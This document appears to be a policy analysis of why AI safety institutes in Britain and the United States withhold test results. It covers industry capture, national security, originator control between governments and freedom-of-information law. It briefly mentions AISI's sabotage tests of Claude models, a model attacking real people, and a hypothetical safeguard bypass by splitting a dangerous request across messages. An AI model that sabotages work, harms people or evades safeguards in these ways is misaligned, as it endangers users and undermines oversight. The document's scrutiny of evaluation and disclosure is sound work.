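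People also move between government and the industry. AISI recruited researchers from leading developers, which is hard to avoid because few others know how to test these systems. Matt Clifford represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit and afterwards described the testing agreement to MPs. He later took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the research agency ARIA. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask what assessment of conflicts of interest had taken place and how the government would protect commercially valuable information. The public has an interest in the answers, though her questions are not evidence of wrongdoing.

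AISI's parent department had other things to gain from the companies. The memorandum with OpenAI also covers possible investment in British computing infrastructure, and the one with Google DeepMind covers a version of Gemini for government departments. The Google DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will not help or hurt the company in bids for public contracts. Even so, a minister hoping to announce a company's investment might not welcome a damaging test report on its models.

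The pattern of publication gives reason to ask whether a company has suppressed a finding, though none of this proves that one has. Google DeepMind dates its testing with AISI to 2023, but no title or summary on AISI's blog names a Google model. The results may have been dull, AISI may have been busy, or a contract may restrict publication. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see the contract.

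CAISI's recent reports have a different bias, because it gives companies that cooperate confidentiality but may publish reports on those that don't. The administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer, yet its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 appeared in July. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese and is not among the companies whose agreements NIST has announced. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* recounts that CAISI had earlier published criticism of the accuracy, security and cost of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. An American who relied on CAISI's reports from 2025 and 2026 would learn mostly about the faults of foreign models.

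*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not release it to the public. Smaller developers objected. Protecting trade secrets can't justify this secrecy, because the White House showed the framework to several competitors.

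The best reply to the worry about capture is that close cooperation gets faults fixed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found. If AISI had treated developers as opponents, it might never have seen the safeguards closely enough to find those weaknesses. AISI has also published results that can't have pleased the companies, such as its sabotage tests of Claude models and its investigation of Mythos 5's attacks on real people. Those publications are strong evidence that Anthropic, at least, does not control what AISI publishes about it.

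The same system cards list no weaknesses found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the companies may have left its findings out. A developer has little reason to describe in its system card a weakness it chose not to repair. In 2024 the Commons committee asked whether any developer had declined to make changes. AISI could answer by publishing a yearly count of the serious weaknesses it had reported and the number still unrepaired when the models went on sale, without naming a company or describing an attack.

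This problem may spread to private testing. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor that publishes an unwelcome finding can lose its fee as well as its access. AISI can still pay its staff after publishing one, because its budget comes from taxpayers.

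## Secrecy for national security

The government may withhold a report on a company's model because the report could help an enemy, even when the company is willing to make it public. Intelligence officials, whose own work is secret, often make that decision.

Publishing a test result can be dangerous for several reasons. The result may help an attacker, for example if it includes a transcript of a model writing a working attack. It may reveal an unfixed flaw in the model or in software the model attacked during the test. It may also show what the state can detect. If a report described the signs testers look for when a model is helping with a weapon, a careful criminal would avoid producing them.

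Most of this danger comes from publishing details. A criminal who read only a summary result, such as "the model completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts", would learn that the model might be worth trying but not how to use it. Publishing other findings, such as that a company had exaggerated the strength of its safeguards, would hurt the company's reputation without necessarily giving anyone a new ability.

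To tell these apart, officials can ask what an enemy could do after reading the report that they couldn't do before.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to CAISI's reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for clients (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), reports that the White House had cancelled an earlier signing after technology executives had already assembled for it. The final version cut the government's early look at new models from 90 days to 30.

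The White House order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", which only people with a security clearance may see. The agencies were to assess the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

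The order lets the agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but has no rule about telling Congress or the public. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination". That phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold, but at least one senator has read it as also covering the sharing of assessments.

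The order does not tell CAISI to stop publishing. On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

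The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic evidently shared this concern, because it had at first given Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. But the order's classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't explain why CAISI should also stop reporting on biology.

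There was also a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. A White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, told the Journal that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", a statement that does not explain the halt.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The request was mild, since he left Cairncross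 to decide what was possible and set no deadline for a reply.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the specific justification for blocking the reports by 1 September. In November, the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center from the Associated Press, according to an AP story carried by ABC News.

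### What the center has published since June

The Associated Press's further claim that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because NIST lists five publications since the reported halt, two of them under the center's new name, CAISSI.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
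| After 14 August 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| Between August and November 2026 | Practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task |

All three models are Chinese. Perhaps the pause never covered foreign models, or officials cleared these reports one by one. If they cleared the GLM-5.2 report, they must have done so quickly, because CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later.

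CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with three named American models, which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards switched off. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Less than six weeks after the reported halt, the US government published a cyber score for the model whose abilities had reportedly helped to cause it.

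The text of the Kimi K3 report, published six days later, is less specific because NIST gives American results as averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Those models gained the most serious kind of control over their target in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

In September 2025 CAISI reported on censorship by DeepSeek's models as well as their security flaws, but its later report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, has no section on censorship. As Khanna pointed out, the Trump administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study whether Chinese models repeat their government's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Fear of helping attackers seems unlikely to explain the omission, since knowing that a chatbot won't criticise the Chinese government does not help anyone break into a network.

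### The security argument

The general argument for withholding results on security grounds has four premises:

1. The most capable AI models could help someone carry out a serious attack.
2. Publishing an institute's findings about those models would make such an attack easier.
3. The institute cannot remove the dangerous part and still publish something useful.
4. The danger outweighs what the public loses by not knowing.

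The first premise is well supported, not least by the institutes' own tests. The other three depend on what the institute wants to publish.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and the 41 flaws it uses already have patches. Anyone can run it on a model they have access to. A criminal who learns that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% gains almost nothing. A foreign intelligence service might gain slightly more, because it could use scores from models with weakened safeguards to choose which one to steal. But developers advertise what their models can do, so spies probably know already. The second premise is therefore very weak for scores on public benchmarks.

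**A finding that a named model passes a danger threshold** is a harder case, because publishing it could attract attackers. On 23 July NIST reported that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify it, by 27 July. The report could have led criminals to the model, but it also gave people who run company networks a few days' warning before the release. Moonshot could not have recalled the weights once people had downloaded them, so delaying the report would mostly have left defenders with less time.

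By contrast, the developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, can strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release. Temporary secrecy gives it time to do so. This is a good argument for delaying disclosure, but it applies only until the developer has fixed the problem.

Sometimes the government's actions reveal a confidential finding. In June the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer. The block made it clear that officials considered the model dangerous, so withholding even a summary of the test results mainly prevented people from judging whether the evidence justified the decision.

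AISI's work suggests that the third premise is usually false for findings like these. That spring, AISI had published cyber results for GPT-5.5, which Digital Today summarised. The model succeeded at 71.4% of AISI's hardest tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. It completed the 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, but no model could complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems. Readers can use these results to decide how worried to be, and the results don't include instructions for either attack.

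The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. CAISI has a private set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and another of sensitive biology questions. Its report describes what the cyber requests are about and how it scored the answers, but doesn't reproduce the requests. Publishing them could give attackers ideas.

Security aside, test questions are also kept secret because a model that has trained on them will score too well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure that no model had seen these questions. It still announced the overall results for about 30 models. Models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best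 about 67%. They also usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

The GLM-5.2 report may show the same problem. GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Mythos Preview on a public set of programming problems and 38 points below it on a private CAISI test, in which models translate programs into other programming languages. A wider gap on the private test is what one would expect if GLM-5.2 had seen some of the public problems in training, but it isn't proof, because the two tests measure different skills.

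NIST also hides test data on much less alarming subjects. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme that tests image analysis in fields such as quantum science and genomics on data the models have never seen. An institute should therefore say whether it is hiding questions because they are dangerous or because publishing them would spoil the test. If the only worry is a spoiled test, it can publish the questions once it stops using them.

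### What silence about American models means

CAISI's focus on Chinese models began before the halt. It assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months after the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, and reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. NIST lists no full assessment devoted to an American model since the joint tests with AISI in late 2024, so the June instruction can't be the only cause of this focus.

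Some of this has an innocent explanation. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers without the companies' permission or a confidentiality agreement.

What the public should infer from the missing reports depends on the rule officials follow. Suppose one in five American models has a serious weakness. If the center never reports on American models, a reader learns nothing from its silence about a particular model, and the chance that the model has a serious weakness is still 20%.

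Now suppose that officials release three quarters of the good results and none of the bad ones. Of 100 models, 20 have a serious weakness and get no report. The other 80 are sound, but 20 of those get no report either, so a model without a report now has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness. These figures are invented, but they show that an American who doesn't know the rule for releasing results can't tell whether a missing report is meaningless or a bad sign.

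The number of faults in the published reports is not enough to show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models that CAISI compared it with, but in the same report the American models were far better at developing cyberattacks. An American model whose safeguards had failed could therefore do more damage than GLM-5.2.

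Selective publication can also make accurate reports less useful. A Brazilian company considering a Chinese model has reason to discount CAISI's criticism of it if the company suspects that CAISI would not report a similar fault in an American model.

### The best case for each side

The government's best argument for secrecy is that test scores that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. For example, if outsiders learned which models the NSA had designated as covered frontier models and also had public test scores for every model, they could estimate the classified threshold. A developer could then train a model to stay just below it.

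CAISI is poorly placed to avoid revealing sensitive facts, because its own tests are unclassified and its staff may not know which facts are sensitive. It was reasonable to pause its reports while several agencies agreed on common rules. The pause also did less harm than stopping the tests would have, because officials could still see the results.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to how long the secrecy has lasted. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation. But the instruction was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. The 60-day deadline for the classified process was 1 August, and the White House finished its unpublished testing framework that month. By late November, NIST still listed no new assessment of an American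 model.

The government also weakened its own argument when CAISI published three cyber scores for American models in July. It can hardly maintain that such scores are too dangerous to publish. AISI has continued to publish findings about named American models on its website, where hostile governments can read them, and AISI has security expertise. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer reports that its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

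Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the classified process, is also weaker than it was. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, the administration has removed a third of the agency's workforce and pushed out almost every senior civil servant there.

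Some critics go further and suspect that officials want to protect the AI industry. They worry, according to ABC News, that the center might alter or mute its findings to help the companies. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt became public, though a company can want more government testing without wanting the results published.

The government has the stronger case for keeping test questions and the exact threshold secret, but the critics have the stronger case on summary results for models already on sale, because CAISI and AISI have both published such results without including instructions for an attack.

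### Delay, redaction and honest summaries

Delaying publication works best with a fixed release date. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and an institute could similarly set a release date for each report. Officials who wanted a longer delay would have to give a reason and set a new date. At present a report stays secret until somebody decides to release it, so officials can keep it secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Some findings, especially about biological weapons, would need much longer than 90 days.

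An institute can also delay publishing its results and combine them, as UK AISI did in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This protects individual findings well, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models.

Redaction means publishing a report with the dangerous passages removed. The GLM-5.2 report comes close to this, since it gives scores from private tests without the questions. Whoever removes the dangerous passages may also remove embarrassing ones. An institute could reduce this risk by marking every cut with its reason, such as "security" or "trade secret", so that overseers with security clearance could compare the redacted and full versions.

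When even a redacted report would reveal too much, an institute can publish a short summary, but the summary needs to include the limits of the test. NIST called its findings on Kimi K3 preliminary and said its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark. It also disclosed that the simulated network contained a deliberate route for an attacker to follow. Without these details, a summary saying that Kimi K3 can attack company networks would have been much more alarming.

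The center's newest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asks for public comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure the help that AI gives people ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Once the guidance is final, the center could announce whether each secret uplift test followed it, and where it did not.

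## Secrecy owed to other governments

AISI and CAISI share findings with each other, and the government that shares a finding usually expects a say in who else reads it. A parliament may therefore need a foreign government's permission to see work that its own taxpayers helped to fund.

### How the institutes work together

The British and American institutes signed their agreement in April 2024. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* summarises it as a plan to test models jointly, share research, exchange staff and "share model access". The agreement isn't legally binding, and any sharing of information is subject to each country's laws and contracts. So if a company's contract with CAISI forbids passing on a result, CAISI can keep that result from AISI without breaking the agreement. Britain also has agreements with Canada, Germany and Australia.

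Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as the American institute had done six months earlier.

The network's joint testing exercises are mainly about method. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. The second compared safeguards in ten languages, and the third covered AI agents. The first two used models whose weights anyone could download, so no government had to reveal a company's secrets to take part. Only the British and American institutes have tested models before release, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1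 in 2024.

Outsiders can read the British-American memorandum, the network's mission statement, and reports giving the methods and results of the joint exercises. The network doesn't publish regular minutes of its meetings, and neither AISI nor CAISI publishes a list of the findings it has received from the other. A joint report presumably needs both governments' approval, so either could delay it.

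### Originator control step by step

Under originator control, a government may pass on information it received from another government only with that government's consent. The rule comes from intelligence work, where a careless disclosure can expose a spy. American rules on classified information presume that unauthorised disclosure of what a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security.

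Suppose institute A, in one country, spends £200,000 testing a new chatbot and finds that the chatbot's safeguards fail when a user splits a dangerous request across several messages.

1. A sends the finding to institute B, in another country, on condition that B asks before showing it to anyone else.
2. B spends £300,000 on follow-up tests, and the two institutes write a joint report.
3. B's national auditor asks for the file, to judge whether B spent the £300,000 well.
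4. B can't hand over A's part without permission, so it writes to A.
5. A refuses, perhaps because its contract with the chatbot's developer forbids further disclosure. Or A never replies, which has the same effect.
6. A's parliament then asks for the joint report, and now B can refuse, because the follow-up tests belong to B.

| Part of the file | Who paid | Who can keep it from A's parliament | Who can keep it from B's parliament |
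|---|---|---|---|
| A's original finding | A's taxpayers | A's own government | A |
| B's follow-up tests | B's taxpayers | B | B's own government, and A if the tests reveal its finding |
| Joint report | Both | B | A |
| The developer's technical details | The developer | The developer, if A's contract allows it | The developer, through A |

The two countries spent £500,000 between them, but neither parliament is guaranteed to see the joint report. The developer may also be able to veto the report's release in B's country, although it signed no agreement there.

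The rule is less rigid in practice than the table suggests. An auditor may have a legal right to see any file a department holds, and a non-binding memorandum can't cancel that right. The government would worry about how its partner might react. The rule also covers only what A supplied, so B could still tell its auditor how many staff worked on the tests, how long the tests took and whether the developer fixed the fault.

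It can be hard even to know whom to ask for consent. If CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reported, a British auditor who asks about an American finding might get permission from the Commerce Department and an objection from the White House. When American officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, the pause could have extended to anything CAISI had given AISI in confidence, without any British minister deciding to keep it from the British public.

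### Would partners stop sharing?

The argument for originator control is that governments share secrets only with partners who keep them. If government A has a finding about a chatbot used in government B's hospitals, patients there are better off if A shares it with only B's officials than if A never shares it. B's parliament gives up some scrutiny, and in return B's government gets warnings it could not have produced itself.

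British courts tested this argument in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. He wanted the courts to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. David Miliband, the foreign secretary, objected that publication would breach the rule and that the United States might then share less. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, partly because an American judge had already published findings about the mistreatment.

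The White House said it was deeply disappointed, but the two countries went on sharing intelligence. Ministers later said the Americans had become more cautious, and in 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order disclosures of this kind. So the threat was real but exaggerated. This one breach involved information that was mostly public already, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a court published an American finding that was still secret.

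Germany found a compromise when a parliamentary inquiry demanded a list of search terms that the American NSA had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service. The service had been using the terms, which included phone numbers and email addresses, to search communications. The government refused to hand over the list because the United States had not consented, but it appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report to the inquiry. Graulich found many search terms aimed at European governments and companies. The inquiry learned this without seeing the list, but it had to rely on a reader whom the government had chosen. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the government's refusal.

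The main objection to requiring a partner government's consent before releasing its information is that governments can use the requirement to avoid scrutiny at home. An official who doesn't want to release an embarrassing report can say that a partner would object, without asking the partner. Two institutes could even agree to treat everything they exchange as confidential, including material that either would otherwise have published. A simple safeguard would be to make the institute ask the partner each time, and publish each year how many requests it sent and how many its partners refused. If the institute sent no requests but still cited its partners when refusing to release files, people would know that it had chosen to keep them secret.

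Publishing a document is also different from showing it to an overseer. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed parts of the report before publication. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing parts could help competitors, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, 4 December, asking for the report in confidence and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it privately to a committee.

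That argument is stronger against a government institute than against a private company, because the institute belongs to the state that the committee oversees. But A may still worry that politicians will leak, and B can't promise they won't.

### Agreeing the terms in advance

B's auditor could not proceed because the two institutes had agreed how to share the finding but not who could inspect it later. In other fields, governments have agreed in advance who can inspect the information they share.

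Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and national security. For certain sensitive AI systems that police and border authorities use, an authority must consult the one that supplied confidential information before disclosing it. The supplying authority can object but can't veto the disclosure. These rules don't affect the authorities' duty to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. The article neither requires nor prohibits terms in such an agreement that provide for auditors or public summaries.

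Nuclear safety has better models. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries report on the safety of their nuclear power stations and question one another about the reports at regular meetings. The discussions are confidential, but the countries must agree on a public summary of the issues they discussed and their conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sends teams of experts to inspect power stations when governments invite them. It releases the teams' reports after 90 days unless the host country objects, whereas information under originator control stays secret unless the originator agrees to release it.

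The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear safety report mostly concerns the country's own reactors, while AISI's most sensitive findings concern foreign companies' products. A government is more willing to publish its own faults than to let someone else expose those of its most valuable industry.

Intelligence oversight deals with the auditor's problem directly. In 2015 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner recommended that originator control should not limit what oversight bodies can see. Canada's intelligence review agency has a legal right to see almost everything the services hold. The law excludes cabinet secrets but not material from foreign partners. Canada has remained in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance it shares with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. This is decent evidence that partners will tolerate such a rule, although outsiders can't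 tell whether they now send Canada less.

AISI's agreements could include similar terms. Each institute could have the right to show shared findings to its national auditor and one named committee, under the same security rules its own staff follow. The partners could agree on a short public summary of each joint test, and treat a request as approved if the other side hasn't answered within 60 days. Some partners would then hold back their most sensitive findings. Both sides could weigh that drawback before signing, which is easier than arguing about it after an auditor has asked for a file.

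### The American request to withhold models from AISI

In September 2026 the American government restricted something more basic than a finding, AISI's access to the models themselves.

The US directive that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June covered all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) described a briefing for MPs on the danger of losing access. A day after the briefing, the Commons science committee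 published its own warning that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies".

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations received the model. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

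On 7 September the AI minister gave Parliament a long written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), on the summer's AI incidents and the government's response. It mentioned AISI's relationships with "counterpart bodies overseas" but not Mythos 5.1. The same day, Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

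By 9 September, the British public had learned from the Financial Times that Anthropic had reportedly withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The spokesperson didn't say why AISI had not tested Anthropic's model. British officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

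Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. On 23 September Narayan (2026) answered a letter from Byrne about AI regulation, promising to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply did not mention AISI's access, though Byrne may not have asked about it.

Politico published the explanation the next day. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior American official's reasons. The official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, that the developers were American, and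 that the White House had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. De Zoete also acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model. MPs were still in recess, so they couldn't question a minister in the Commons.

It is unclear how many models AISI missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, apparently over Opus 5.5, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The official claimed that the policy covered "every" new model, but AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, so the claim can be true only if American testers had finished with that model first.

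On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). So the public learned about both the request and its reversal from newspapers, without seeing the terms of either.

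The usual figure for the interruption, 17 days, is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal, without AISI having tested it. If the White House's request was the reason, as Butcher writes, officials must have made it by 1 September.

MPs could not question the people involved until 13 October, six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1 and two days after the Telegraph reported that the problem had been solved. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists de Zoete as a witness that afternoon, after a panel with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The committee recorded in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it asked the companies how they worked with AISI.

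The United States has some reason to go first. If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and banks use, it makes sense to repair those flaws before more people have the model. But keeping the model from AISI, a government testing body, does little to stop criminals. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued that cutting off allies' institutes would not prepare the United States for an AI-related crisis and would weaken the evidence governments rely on. A model that AISI has not tested may also reach American users with faults that CAISI had no time to find. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

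The episode also weakens the case for originator control. The official cited the companies' nationality, not a British leak, and that reason would have applied however well AISI kept secrets. Keeping secrets may be necessary for a partner to cooperate, but it clearly doesn't guarantee cooperation.

British ministers had a reason to keep quiet, because Narayan was trying to change the White House's mind and a public row might have made that harder. This could justify keeping the negotiations secret for a few weeks, but not leaving Parliament to learn from a newspaper that AISI had missed a major model. Ministers could have told a committee in confidence.

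In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also noted that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

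Parliament has more control over what its own ministers tell it. It could require them to inform a committee within a week whenever a developer releases a major model that AISI has not tested. One more sentence in Narayan's statement of 7 September would have met that deadline.

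## What citizens can obtain through freedom of information law

Anyone can ask AISI for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A British public body must tell the requester whether it holds the information and, if it does, release it, unless an exemption (a legal ground for withholding information) applies. The requester doesn't have to be British or give a reason, so a Kenyan who uses a model that AISI tested has the same right to ask as a British taxpayer.

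### How a British request works

AISI's parent department answers requests on its behalf. Since the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, that has been the Cabinet Office. (The research agency ARIA, by contrast, is outside the Act.)

The department has 20 working days to reply, or longer if it needs time to weigh the public interest. It only has to provide recorded information it already holds. It may refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. A request for all of AISI's correspondence with OpenAI would easily exceed that limit, while a question about one test of one model probably wouldn't.

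A requester who is unhappy with the answer can first ask the department to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an independent regulator that can order the department to release the information. Both steps are free. Either side can appeal the ICO's decision to a tribunal, and from there to higher courts on points of law.

A cabinet minister can veto an order to release information, although a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on Prince Charles's letters to ministers made the veto much harder to use. A minister can also sign a certificate stating that an exemption is necessary for national security. The certificate counts as conclusive evidence unless the tribunal quashes it.

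### The exemptions that matter for AISI

The Act has more than twenty exemptions. These are the ones the Cabinet Office would be most likely to use against a request about AISI's tests.

| Section | What it covers | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies such as GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Other information, if withholding it is necessary for national security | Yes |
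| 27 | Information that would harm relations with another country, or that another country supplied in confidence | Yes |
| 35 | The formulation or development of government policy | Yes |
| 41 | Information that somebody outside the department supplied in confidence | Not formally |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information that would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

Where the public interest test applies, officials who find that an exemption covers the information must then compare the public interest in secrecy with the public interest in disclosure. They may withhold the information only if the case for secrecy is stronger. If the two are equal, they have to release it.

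According to The National Archives, the ICO supports a wide reading of "relates to" in section 23. If AISI ran a cyber test with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the department might therefore be able to withhold the results under section 23 without applying the public interest test that section 24 requires.

Section 27 protects shared information less strongly than originator control does, because the public interest test still applies. If CAISI sends AISI a finding in confidence, section 27 covers it, but the ICO could in principle order its release over American objections. The ICO would probably need a very strong reason, since the likely damage to relations with the United States counts in favour of secrecy.

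Section 41 has no formal public interest test, but it applies only if the person who supplied the information could win a lawsuit over its release. British courts won't enforce a duty of confidence when the public interest in disclosure is stronger. Officials therefore still have to weigh the public interest, but under this section the requester's case for disclosure must be stronger than the case for confidentiality.

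Section 35 is unusual because it covers any information that relates to making policy, whether or not the department can show that release would do harm. The Home Office used this exemption, together with section 41, when someone asked for its evaluation of a pilot of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records that the Commissioner accepted both grounds. The decision is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants AISI's results, because it treats a technical evaluation as part of making policy. But the Home Office was deciding whether to use the tools itself, and many of AISI's tests concern products that the public already uses.

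### What requesters have received

Three requests from September 2024 show how the Act works for questions about money and people. DSIT's *Response* (2024) gives the cost of the Bletchley Park summit as a single figure, £27.7 million, nearly half of AISI's yearly budget in the Spending Review. DSIT answered in less than three weeks.

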